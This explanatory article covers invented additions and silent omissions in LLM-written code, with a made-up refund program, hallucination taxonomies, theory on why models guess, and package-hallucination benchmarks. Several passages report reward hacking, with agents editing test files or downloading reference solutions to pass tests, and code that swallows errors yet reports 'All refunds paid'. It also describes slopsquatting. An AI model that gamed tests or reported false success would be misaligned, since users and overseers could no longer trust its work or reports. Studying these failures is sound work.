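# Errors in Code Written by Language Models: Invented Additions, Silent Omissions and How to Catch Them

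## Two ways generated code goes wrong: what is added and what is left out

Synthetic code, or generated code, is code that a language model writes. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the model returns source code that the programmer can run, edit or add to an existing project. Dasu, Kundu and Tan note in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) that much of the code in working software now comes from language models, whether programmers use a dedicated coding tool like GitHub Copilot or an ordinary chatbot.

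Two kinds of mistake in generated code are easy to overlook. The code can contain something that is not supported by the task, the project or any real library, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. It can also lack something the task needed, such as a check that stops a payment from going out twice. Researchers call the invented function a "hallucination", but they disagree about whether the missing check is one too, which affects most of the statistics on the subject.

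### How a language model writes code

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token and appends it, and the calculation starts again on the longer text. If x is the request and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of a program, the probability of the whole program is the product of the steps:

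P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor reflects how well a token fits the text before it, given the patterns in the training data, not whether a package exists or whether the finished program does what the user asked. A model can therefore give a high probability to code that is factually wrong, as Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*.

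Training sets these probabilities. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text and code. Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning then makes well-rated answers more probable and badly rated ones less so. Gao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning gives the model examples of what to write but no explicit signal about which tokens to avoid, while reinforcement learning can supply that signal.

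A coding agent is a language model that reads a project, edits files and runs commands by itself to finish a task. It works in a loop of planning, writing, running and revising. When a run fails, the error message becomes part of the model's input, so the agent has a chance to fix any fault that produces a message.

### How programmers check code

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Every test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the program's behaviour is right, such as a known answer. Static analysis examines the text and structure of code without running it. Mypy and Pyright, two static analysis tools for Python, can compare a program's calls with descriptions of what its libraries contain. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tests both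 tools. In code review, another person or model reads the change. Many shared projects use pull requests, which are proposed changes that are reviewed before being added to the project.

These checks are better at finding additions than omissions. An analyser can look in the library to confirm that a function does not exist, but it has no list of everything the task needed. A test can expose a missing feature only if whoever wrote the test thought of that feature.

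### A refund program with four faults

Suppose a programmer asks for a program that reads a file of refunds and pays each one once. The following Python program is a made-up example of what a model might return, with a placeholder for the package name.

```python
import csv
import no_such_payment_package as payments

def pay_refunds(path):
    with open(path) as file:
        for row in csv.DictReader(file):
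            try:
                amount = round(float(row["amount"]))
                payments.send(row["customer"], amount)
            except Exception:
                pass
    return "All refunds paid"

print(pay_refunds("refunds.csv"))
```

The program imports a package that does not exist. It rounds every amount to a whole number, though nobody asked for rounding. Its `except Exception: pass` discards every error raised while handling a refund, and the function then returns "All refunds paid" whatever happened. It never checks for duplicates, although the request included the word "once".

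Only the import produces an error message. Python stops at the second line with a `ModuleNotFoundError`, before any money has moved. A programmer or a coding agent would probably respond by putting in a real payment package, and the program would then run to the end. Suppose the file holds these rows:

```
refund_id,customer,amount
R1,Ana,12.40
R2,Ben,8.75
R2,Ben,8.75
R3,Cem,$20.00
```

Ana receives 12 instead of 12.40. Ben receives 9 twice instead of 8.75 once. Cem receives nothing, because Python cannot convert "$20.00" to a number and the program discards the error. The screen shows "All refunds paid", although the three customers received 30 in total instead of 41.15.

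A test could easily miss all of this. If the test file holds one refund of 10.00 and a stand-in replaces the payment service, the program passes, because rounding changes nothing, no conversion fails and there is no duplicate to pay.

The catch-all handler can also hide faults that would otherwise be obvious. Suppose the replacement package is real but has no function called `send`. Python raises an `AttributeError` at every payment attempt, the handler discards each error, and the program pays nobody while still returning its success message.

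### Added or missing, loud or silent

A hallucinated token, such as the rounding or the fake import, is a piece of generated code that nothing in the task, the project or the real libraries supports. The import is also an invented name, which is a hallucinated token that refers to a nonexistent package, function or parameter. A silent omission, such as the missing duplicate check, is something the task needed and the code lacks, with no error message or note to show it. A silent failure is any fault in code that runs and passes the available tests, whether it comes from something added or something missing.

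The table sorts examples by these two distinctions. The refund program contains no loud omission, so that cell describes a variant of it.

| | Loud: an error message appears | Silent: the code runs and passes its tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Added** | The program imports `no_such_payment_package`, and Python stops with a `ModuleNotFoundError`. | The program rounds 12.40 to 12. |
| **Missing** | The program lacks the line `import csv`, and Python stops with a `NameError` when it reaches `csv.DictReader`. | The program has no duplicate check and pays Ben twice. |

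Invented names in Python tend to raise errors when the code runs. According to Miranda-Pena and colleagues, a nonexistent package raises a `ModuleNotFoundError`, a nonexistent function an `AttributeError` or `ImportError`, and a nonexistent parameter a `TypeError`. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give real cases in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*. One model wrote `datetime.timedelta(year=1)`, although Python's function for time intervals has no `year` parameter. Another model called the function `generate_default_schema()` in a project where the actual function was named `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`.

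An invented package name causes an installation error unless someone has created a package with that name. Programmers install shared code by name from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a malicious package under a name that language models tend to invent. Installation then succeeds, and the programmer sees no error.

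Whether a fault in a program's logic is caught depends on the tests. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, had three models repair known bugs in Java projects and compared a sample of the repairs with the developers' own. In one case the developers had added a special exemption for a single kind of program element, and GPT-5 exempted a second kind as well. In another, the developers had corrected the treatment of null, Java's marker for an absent value, in two places, but Claude corrected it in only one. Code with either fault still compiles, and it fails a test only if the test runs the affected path. Of all the repairs that Cai and colleagues judged faulty, 16.38% passed every test the developers had written.

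Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) turn the same idea into a sequence of checks in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. They ask whether a patch parses, whether it passes the available functional checks, whether a static security scanner flags it, and whether a scoring rule rates it as exploitable. A patch that fails either of the first two checks is an explicit failure. One that passes both but fails a later one is a candidate silent failure, which a person then confirms or rejects. In their example, an agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, and the tests used only harmless inputs. Their definition covers only security weaknesses, which they sort into omission, inadequacy and introduction. The refund program's fault is in arithmetic and bookkeeping, and a security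 scanner is not designed to flag the missing duplicate check.

Invented additions do not always cause obvious failures. Dasu and colleagues labelled each hallucination in their experiment by the earliest tool that would catch it. Some would stop the code from parsing, and others would cause a failure when the programmer tried to install, import or call something. But in 43% of cases the code could compile and run, and the only error was a false claim in a comment, a name or the accompanying explanation. Their experiment used requests that no program could satisfy, so the share may differ in ordinary work.

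### What the published classifications count as a hallucination

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the narrowest of the detailed classifications in *Beyond Functional Correctness*. They define a code hallucination as an explicit conflict between the generated code and an established fact, which may come from the request, the surrounding code or general knowledge. They aim to separate failures to retain or recall information from failures of reasoning. Since an observer usually sees only the finished code, they count a case as a hallucination only when the conflict is immediate and obvious.

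Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a task about a number sequence in which the value at position 1 must be 3. One program sets it to 1, which contradicts the request, so it is a hallucination. Another program uses 3 correctly but then reads a list element that it has not yet computed. That program is just as broken, but they call its fault a reasoning error and exclude it. They also exclude syntax errors and, more importantly here, incomplete implementation, where the code meets some of the requirements and contradicts none. The remaining errors fall into three main categories: conflicts with the requirements, inconsistencies within the code (such as an undefined variable) and conflicts with knowledge about libraries, algorithms or mathematics. These contain 12 more specific categories.

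Zhang and colleagues also have three main categories, with eight types, but they draw the boundaries differently. They count omissions, because they divide violations of functional requirements into wrong functionality and missing functionality. Their example is a model that ignored an instruction about time zones. Both teams used the 230 Python tasks of CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real projects, so one team could count an incomplete answer that the other would exclude. An earlier taxonomy by Liu and colleagues had different categories (intent-conflicting, context deviation and knowledge-conflicting), and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) still summarises that version, which could confuse readers.

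In their survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) define hallucination broadly. They sort hallucinations by the observable error, regardless of cause, into syntactic, runtime, functional and quality problems. These include missing blocks of code, missing corner cases, wrong arithmetic, security weaknesses and needlessly cluttered code. Two people can apply the scheme without guessing what happened inside the model, but it counts almost any defect as a hallucination, so the word means little more than "bug". Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024) had already used a similarly broad definition in *CodeHalu*, where errors that stop a program are a subset of hallucinations. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also includes syntactically invalid code, whereas Miranda-Pena and colleagues compare a syntax error to a slip of grammar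 and exclude it.

The literature review by Gao and colleagues, which covers 60 papers, is inconsistent about what counts as a hallucination. It defines a hallucination narrowly, as output that relies on fabricated, nonexistent or unsupported elements, and distinguishes it from an ordinary generation error. Yet its categories include violations of logic flow and violations of functional requirements, such as a bubble sort in place of the requested merge sort. A later comparison of hallucinations with mistakes lists "wrong logic" as a mistake.

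The confusion comes from two different purposes. A researcher who wants to know why models fabricate has good reason to set ordinary bugs aside. Someone deciding whether to release a program cares whether it works, and for that purpose the missing duplicate check matters at least as much as the fake import. Omissions also fit the narrow definition badly, since there is no unsupported piece of code to point at. As a practical test, Dasu and colleagues suggest imagining a flawless debugger and asking whether it could repair the program while keeping the libraries, algorithms and claims the program depends on. By that test the fake import is a hallucination, because someone has to replace it, while the duplicate check looks like an ordinary error that a debugger could fix by adding a few lines. The line is not always clear, though, because they also describe as hallucination a case where the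 model ignores a stated constraint while claiming to satisfy it, and "All refunds paid" comes close to that.

Others have stopped relying on the word "hallucination". *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) accepts that hallucination overlaps with other bug categories. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) preferred precise labels such as "non-existing function/attribute" in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, which catalogues 87 types of problem from real projects.

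| Work | Does a missing feature count? | Does an ordinary logic bug count? | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 33.04% for GPT-4 |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Only if it plainly contradicts a stated fact | 36.35% of 3,120 programs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Shares of each type only |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None (survey) |
| Gao and colleagues | Unclear | Contradictory | None (review) |
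| Miranda-Pena and colleagues | No | No | 8.1% to 40% of responses |
| Dasu and colleagues | Only in some cases | No | 54% of responses to impossible requests |
| Cai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 72.7% of 812 repairs |

These rates cannot be ranked against one another because the studies counted different things. This is true even of the figures from Tian and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues, which are only about three points apart. Of the 3,120 programs that Liu and colleagues examined, 1,962 contained errors, and 899 of those had no hallucination by their definition. Another 71 programs had a hallucination but no error. Counting every program with either problem would raise their rate for the same programs from 36% to 65%.

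The choice of tasks matters as much. Tian and colleagues built their benchmark from problems on which models had often failed, so their 33% does not estimate how often GPT-4 went wrong in everyday use. Within that benchmark, GPT-4's rate was 0.57% on the samples for faulty module imports and 85.76% on those for logic that departs from the instructions. The 54% from Dasu and colleagues comes from requests where any attempt at a solution would count toward the rate. Some published percentages are shares of the hallucinations found, not rates of hallucination. For example, Zhang and colleagues classed 43.53% of the hallucinations they found as conflicts with task requirements. Many of the models in the 2024 studies are also long out of date.

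After someone replaces the fake import in the refund program with a working package, the number of hallucinations left depends on the definition used. Under the definition of Miranda-Pena and colleagues there are none, because every library feature the program uses now exists. Liu and colleagues would probably count the rounding, because it changes the amount the file specifies, and exclude the missing duplicate check as incomplete implementation. Zhang and colleagues would count both errors.

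## Theory: why predicting the next token adds and omits code

The fake import and the missing duplicate check in the refund program probably have different causes. A model invents a package name by guessing a fact wrong, but it can omit a check by accurately imitating existing code, much of which lacks the check too. Researchers have proved theorems about wrong guesses, but explanations of missing code are much less formal.

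### Why a well-trained model still makes errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares writing an answer with the easier job of judging whether a finished answer is valid. It proves that a model fitted closely to its training text will write errors if its probabilities do not separate valid answers from plausible wrong ones. The main example is people's birthdays, but the proof does not depend on the subject, so it applies equally to code.

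For a given request, let V be the set of valid answers and E the set of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items are valid answers from the training text and half are errors picked at random. They turn the language model into a judge with a simple rule, which accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_judge is the share of test items that this judge gets wrong, and err is the share of the model's own answers that are errors, then

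err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are far more possible errors than valid answers. When there are many requests, the numerator is the largest number of valid answers to any request, and the denominator is the smallest number of errors for any request. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of training text that the judge accepts and the share of the model's output that it accepts.

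The proof uses the fact that the test is half valid answers and half errors, so twice the judge's error rate equals the share of valid text it rejects plus the share of possible errors it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so accepted errors make up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of E. Now suppose the judge rejects 20% of valid text. If δ is near zero, about 20% of the model's output must also fall below the threshold. Valid answers below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of that 20% must be errors.

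For example, suppose programmers make 100 different requests for a package, all equally often, and each request has one correct name and 99 plausible names that do not exist. The model has learned the correct name for 80 requests and always gives it. It has learned nothing about the other 20, so it gives each of the 100 possible names for a request a probability of 1%. This is below the threshold of 1/99, or about 1.01%, so the judge rejects all of these names, including the correct ones. It therefore rejects 20% of the valid answers and accepts no errors, which makes err_judge 10%. Here δ is zero, because the judge accepts 80% of the training text and 80% of the model's output. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 20% − 1%, or 19%. The true rate is 19.8%, because the model picks a wrong name 99% of the time for 20% of the requests.

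The model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" to the 20 requests. But its output would then differ from the training text, in which somebody always names a package. In the example, δ would rise to 20% and the lower bound would disappear. Because a model can avoid errors this way, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining. They argue that δ is usually small after pretraining because the standard training method would already have scaled the accepted answers' probabilities up or down if that improved the fit. As evidence, they reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

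### Facts that appear only once

The inequality does not show which facts a model will fail to learn. For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. Suppose a training set holds ten examples that each match a job to a package. Five are about spreadsheets, three about web requests, and the other two are about jobs that each appear only once. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

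The model may have learned those two rare examples well, but they indicate how much is missing from its training data. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next observation will be something new as the share of past observations that occurred only once. If a fifth of the training examples are about jobs that came up once, then roughly a fifth of future requests will be about jobs that never came up. A model that names a package for one of those unseen jobs will usually be wrong.

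Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, a model trained on N examples of such facts satisfies

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is again the smallest number of errors for any request. The third term makes the bound useless for small training sets, including the ten examples above. With a singleton rate of 20%, 99 wrong names per request and δ at zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 6%, while 100 million guarantee about 16.5%. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate, so for large N the bound can't be much improved. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without requests or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

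Package names fit the assumptions only loosely. The theorem treats each correct answer as a random choice, but programmers tend to name packages after what they do. This helps a model guess real names, but it also makes invented ones look plausible. Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors and that users ask the same mix of questions as appears in the text. They expect more errors when either assumption fails. Private code is an obvious case. Michael Pradel, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, points out in *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, published in Communications of the ACM, that public training data doesn't include a company's own code. The names of its internal functions therefore appear in the training text zero times rather than once.

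### Forced completion

A model can also invent code because the tokens it has already written limit what can follow. In a Python project, the command `pip install` needs a package name after it and has no standard way to express doubt. Joseph Spracklen, who led a study of invented package names, told Communications of the ACM that models can "pin themselves in a corner". Only a finite list of packages exists, and a model may begin a name with tokens that no real package name starts with.

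A hypothetical registry has three packages, `sun-maps`, `sun-data` and `tidewatch`. A model asked for tide tables writes `pip install tide`, then adds a hyphen because hyphens are common in package names. No package in the registry begins with `tide-`, so any name the model completes from there will be invented. It might write `tide-data` or `tide-maps`, and either would look reasonable to a programmer who doesn't know the registry.

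Kalai and colleagues give less weight to the token-by-token process and trace errors to the fitting of probabilities. Computation aside, they consider generating one token at a time no more significant than speaking one word at a time. The two accounts are compatible. A model that matched the training text exactly would give the hyphen after `tide` a probability of zero, because nobody had ever written it. The model must first get some probability wrong. Once it has chosen a bad token, it has to finish the name, and the result is a complete invented name.

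### Omission as imitation

As a simplified example of omission, suppose that 40% of the functions in the training text that resemble the requested one contain a duplicate check. Suppose also that the model has learned this proportion exactly and that a single choice decides whether the check appears. The check never appears if the software running the model always picks the most likely continuation, and it is missing 60% of the time if the software samples in proportion to the probabilities.

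Many systems let users adjust the sampling with a setting called temperature, and low values favour likely continuations. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. A check that had a 40% chance of appearing then has a chance of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. If a function needs three independent checks, each with a 40% chance of appearing, proportional sampling produces all three only 6.4% of the time.

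Real models are more complicated than this example. A check consists of many tokens and can go in several places, and the wording of the request changes the probabilities. The word "once" in the refund request should make a duplicate check more likely, and later training can change the proportions again. The example still shows why omission differs from invention. Its model makes no statistical mistake, because it accurately reproduces the training text, including the omissions. The theorems of Kalai and colleagues don't cover this case, since they assume that all the training text is valid.

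Sometimes the request lacks information the model needs. The refund request included the word "once", but it didn't specify what to do with an unreadable amount such as "$20.00". Suppose half of the people who send that exact request want the program to stop at such a row, and the other half want it to skip the row and keep a list of skipped rows. The model receives the same input from both groups, so its output probabilities are the same for both. Whatever it writes, on average at least half of these users will get something they did not want, unless the program offers a choice or the model asks first. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their framework, giving the example of someone who asks about phones but means landlines. Their definition of an error depends only on the request and the answer, so it doesn't count an answer as wrong for violating a requirement the user left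 out. Comparing several generated programs is a partial remedy, because disagreement among them puts a lower bound on how many are wrong, as the section on tests and specifications explains.

### How grading can reward guessing

Developers could in principle use later training to teach models to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If a model has a 30% chance of naming the right package, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is better whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine use right-or-wrong grading as their main measure and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model repairs a software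 project and scores only if the patch passes the tests. A request for clarification therefore scores zero, even when the task is ambiguous.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If t is the required confidence, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, and should decline to answer. At 95%, it would expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points, and should answer. Letting a model search a registry or a project removes many reasons to guess, but when the search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess.

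Although the arithmetic is certain, Kalai and colleagues only infer its effect on training, which is that developers who want high benchmark scores end up training models to guess. They do not test this by training one model under each grading scheme. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala called it "entirely theoretical". Their paper also cites studies in which training on human or AI feedback reduced hallucinations, so later training does not always increase them.

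### Does later training favour code that hides failure?

A related hypothesis is that reinforcement learning for code favors faults that stay silent, because programs often receive a reward for passing tests. In a minimal version from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is 1.0 if the tests pass and 0.0 if they fail or take too long. The refund program, once it had a working payment package, would get 1.0 on a test with a single refund of 10.00. A program that stopped and reported that it could not find a payment package would get 0.0, the same reward as gibberish.

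Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, calls the general idea the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. He suggests that human raters and simple tests penalise a crash more than a wrong or incomplete result. Over many rounds of training, models would then learn to write code that catches errors and carries on. The hypothesis predicts code like the catch-all handler in the refund program, but the prediction depends on the tests. A test that feeds in a bad row and expects an error would reward code that raises one, while a test with no bad rows would give the same reward with or without the handler.

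Parris tested the prediction with a scanner that looks for patterns such as swallowed exceptions, where code catches an error and discards it. He compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 files from human programmers, matched by language and size. The scanner found 0.435 high-severity problems per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, and the AI rate was higher in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript alike. Among the checks he lists, the gap was largest for exception handling, with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human files. Several other checks were close to even, and human code did worse at supervising background tasks. In his earlier pilot, with 300 files per group, the overall gap was smaller and there was almost no difference in Python.

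These results fit the hypothesis but are weak evidence for the cause it proposes. Parris designed the checks around the hypothesis, and he notes that a flagged pattern is not always a defect. The two groups may also contain different kinds of software. More importantly, the comparison cannot separate the effects of later training from those of pretraining. A model could have learned from public code both to add catch-all handlers and to leave out a duplicate check. Comparing base models with feedback-trained models on the same tasks would help most, and Parris lists that experiment as future work.

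*LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, gives more direct evidence that agents can earn test-based rewards without doing the intended task. Before the system had defences against shortcuts, agents read the project's version history, which could contain the answer, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases. They edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% and downloaded the reference solution in 1.9%. A reward based only on passing tests can reinforce all of these shortcuts. However, the figures don't show that such training makes agents swallow exceptions or leave out checks in ordinary work.

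The evidence about pleasing users is more limited. Jamie Twiss of Carrington Labs gave nine versions of ChatGPT and Claude some Python code that referred to a nonexistent data column. AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026) reports that GPT-4 handled it well in all ten trials and GPT-4.1 in nine, while GPT-5 produced plausible but incorrect solutions every time. The proposed explanation is that developers trained newer models on whether users accepted their code. But this was a single task, and the models differed in many other ways. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) has a similar impression of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, based on use rather than measurement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he describes it as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

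### Guessing rates in current models

If pretraining alone determined how often models guess, models with similar knowledge should guess at similar rates. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that declines whenever it would have been wrong scores 0%, and one that never declines scores 100%. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

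| Model | Developer | Published in 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

Comparisons within one company are more informative, because successive models are likely to have more in common. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Google's rate had earlier dropped by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Falls this large with little new knowledge suggest that training choices strongly influence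 guessing, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. The figures do not show which choices matter, and they do not directly test the effect of right-or-wrong grading.

A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in a ranking from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The rate also doesn't measure how many questions a model gets right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly, so its 11% rate applies only to the other 42%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions.

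AA-Omniscience does not test code writing. Its results may be somewhat relevant to invented names, because declining to answer a factual question is somewhat like declining to invent a package name. They are much less relevant to omissions, because a model that leaves out a duplicate check was not asked a question it could decline to answer.

### Why the theory gives no rates

None of these arguments is enough to predict how often a model's code will be wrong. Applying the singleton bound to package names would require counting how often each fact about a package appears in the training text, and for most commercial models only the developer could do that. Even then, the result would be a minimum error rate for the base model, while programmers use models that have had further training and can often search the web or run code. The 40% in the account of omission is a made-up figure, and the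 true share would differ for every kind of check. The hypothesis about later training gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

More recent theory does not fill this gap. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, 2026) studies an idealised algorithm that sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. It proves that some collections of languages cannot be generated with finitely many errors but can be generated with infinitely many, even if the errors become so rare that their long-run share is zero. In such proofs, the mathematician sets the error rate as a condition and does not measure it in any existing model.

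## Benchmark experiments on invented names and unrequested code

Invented package names are fairly easy to measure. A researcher gives a model thousands of programming requests, extracts every package name from the answers and looks each one up in the registry. Any name not listed there counts as invented. There is no similar list for checking unrequested code, such as the rounding in the refund program, which is why far fewer experiments cover it.

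### Invented package names in 2024 and 2026

*We Have a Package for You!*, by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, is the usual baseline for invented package names. It examined 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names in total.

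For *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) gave language models coding requests and collected the package names they produced. About half of the requests were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of real packages. The researchers took names from the install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which might help with the original question. When they repeated requests that had produced invented names, ten times each, about 45% of the names came back every time and about 60% came back at least once. Models therefore produce many invented names consistently rather than by chance, so an attacker can predict them.

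The 2024 models are now old. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same requests to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). The table gives his results. A mention is a single reference to a package, and an answer counts as affected if it contains at least one invented name.

| Model | Invented share of mentions | Affected share of answers | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | No usable code |
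|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer. It returned no usable code for almost a third of the requests, and an answer without code contains no package names. Churilov ran this model at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so its figures may not represent normal use.

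Commercial models had hardly improved in two years. The best of the five matched the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate was 3.59%. Open models changed more. In 2024 they averaged about four times the commercial rate, but DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can download, now falls within the commercial range. It is only one strong open model, though, and Churilov does not claim that smaller ones have caught up.

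The source of the requests affected the rate of invented names more than the choice of model did. Across all five models, 2.28% of mentions were invented in one set of Stack Overflow questions and 3.10% in the other. For requests written by a language model, the rates were 4.79% and 5.44%. Churilov suggests that artificial requests differ more from the models' training data. A company whose programmers ask about unusual tools might therefore get more invented names than one whose programmers ask common questions.

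The comparison with 2024 is not exact. Spracklen's requests have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates of invented names. The studies also collected names differently. Churilov took them from import statements and install commands, while part of the 2024 count came from asking the models for lists of packages.

Churilov's five models are older than those in the table of guessing rates above, and he did not test any of them as coding agents, which can search the web or the registry before picking a package. Park tested such agents in *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro. According to TrendAI's summary, *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages*, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and a version of Cursor with registry checks all reduced the number of invented names but did not eliminate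 them. Cyber Security News puts the reduction at about half, compared with models working alone, and reports that those models sometimes invented two to four names at once when a request combined several new libraries. These figures give no rate per mention, and they come from a company that sells security products. They make it likely that agents invent fewer names than Churilov's results suggest, but they don't show how many fewer.

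### Correct code that counts as an invention

Looking names up in a registry can still miscount the invented ones. The first three versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of about 4.6% to 6.1%, and the November 2026 version corrects them, lowering the rate for every model by about a fifth.

Most of the excess came from packages whose install name differs from their import name. For example, a Python programmer installs `PyYAML` to read YAML files but writes `import yaml` in the program. A researcher who extracts `yaml` and looks for a package of that name can mistake correct code for an invention. The earlier versions also relied on package lists from 2025, so a package published between the date of the list and April 2026 looked invented.

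For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections reduced the number of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were import names of real packages and 51 were names of packages that already existed when the model mentioned them. Another 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, and the remaining 12 were unclear cases or spelling variants.

In the new version, Churilov checks each name against the live registries in two ways and repeats both checks at least 12 hours later. He also compares each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, so a name still counts as invented if someone registered the package after the model had named it. Some errors probably remain. The list that matches import names to packages covers only about 1,157 common cases, so he may still count some correct code as invented. He also did not extract names from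 several newer installation tools, which could instead make the rates too low.

### Where the names come from

An invented name may still have a source in the training text. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched large collections of text for names that eight models had apparently invented. In the best-known result, 21 of 29 names from Llama 3 70B (72%) appeared in C4, a public collection of web pages.

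That figure is the highest of the eight, and it comes from a stand-in for the model's training data, which its developer had not released. Ravichander and colleagues used C4 for all the Llama models and another public collection for the GPT models. OLMo was the only model with disclosed training data, and its share was 38% (28 of 73 names). The OLMo figure is more reliable, although it describes a single small model.

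For five names per model, the researchers also read some of the matching documents. Some names referred to another file in the same project. A line such as `import my_adapter` is correct in a project that contains `my_adapter.py`, but it fails when a model copies it into a program without that file. Other names belonged to a class or function inside a package, or came from programs in a language other than Python. Some belonged to packages that had become obsolete since the document was written. The rest referred to packages that have a different name in the registry.

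The last group suggests that some of the 72% is a counting error of the kind that Churilov corrected. The examples that Ravichander and colleagues print for Llama 3 70B and other models include `rest_framework` and `win32com`, which are real import names for packages that programmers install as `djangorestframework` and `pywin32`. Such names appear in training text because human programmers use them correctly.

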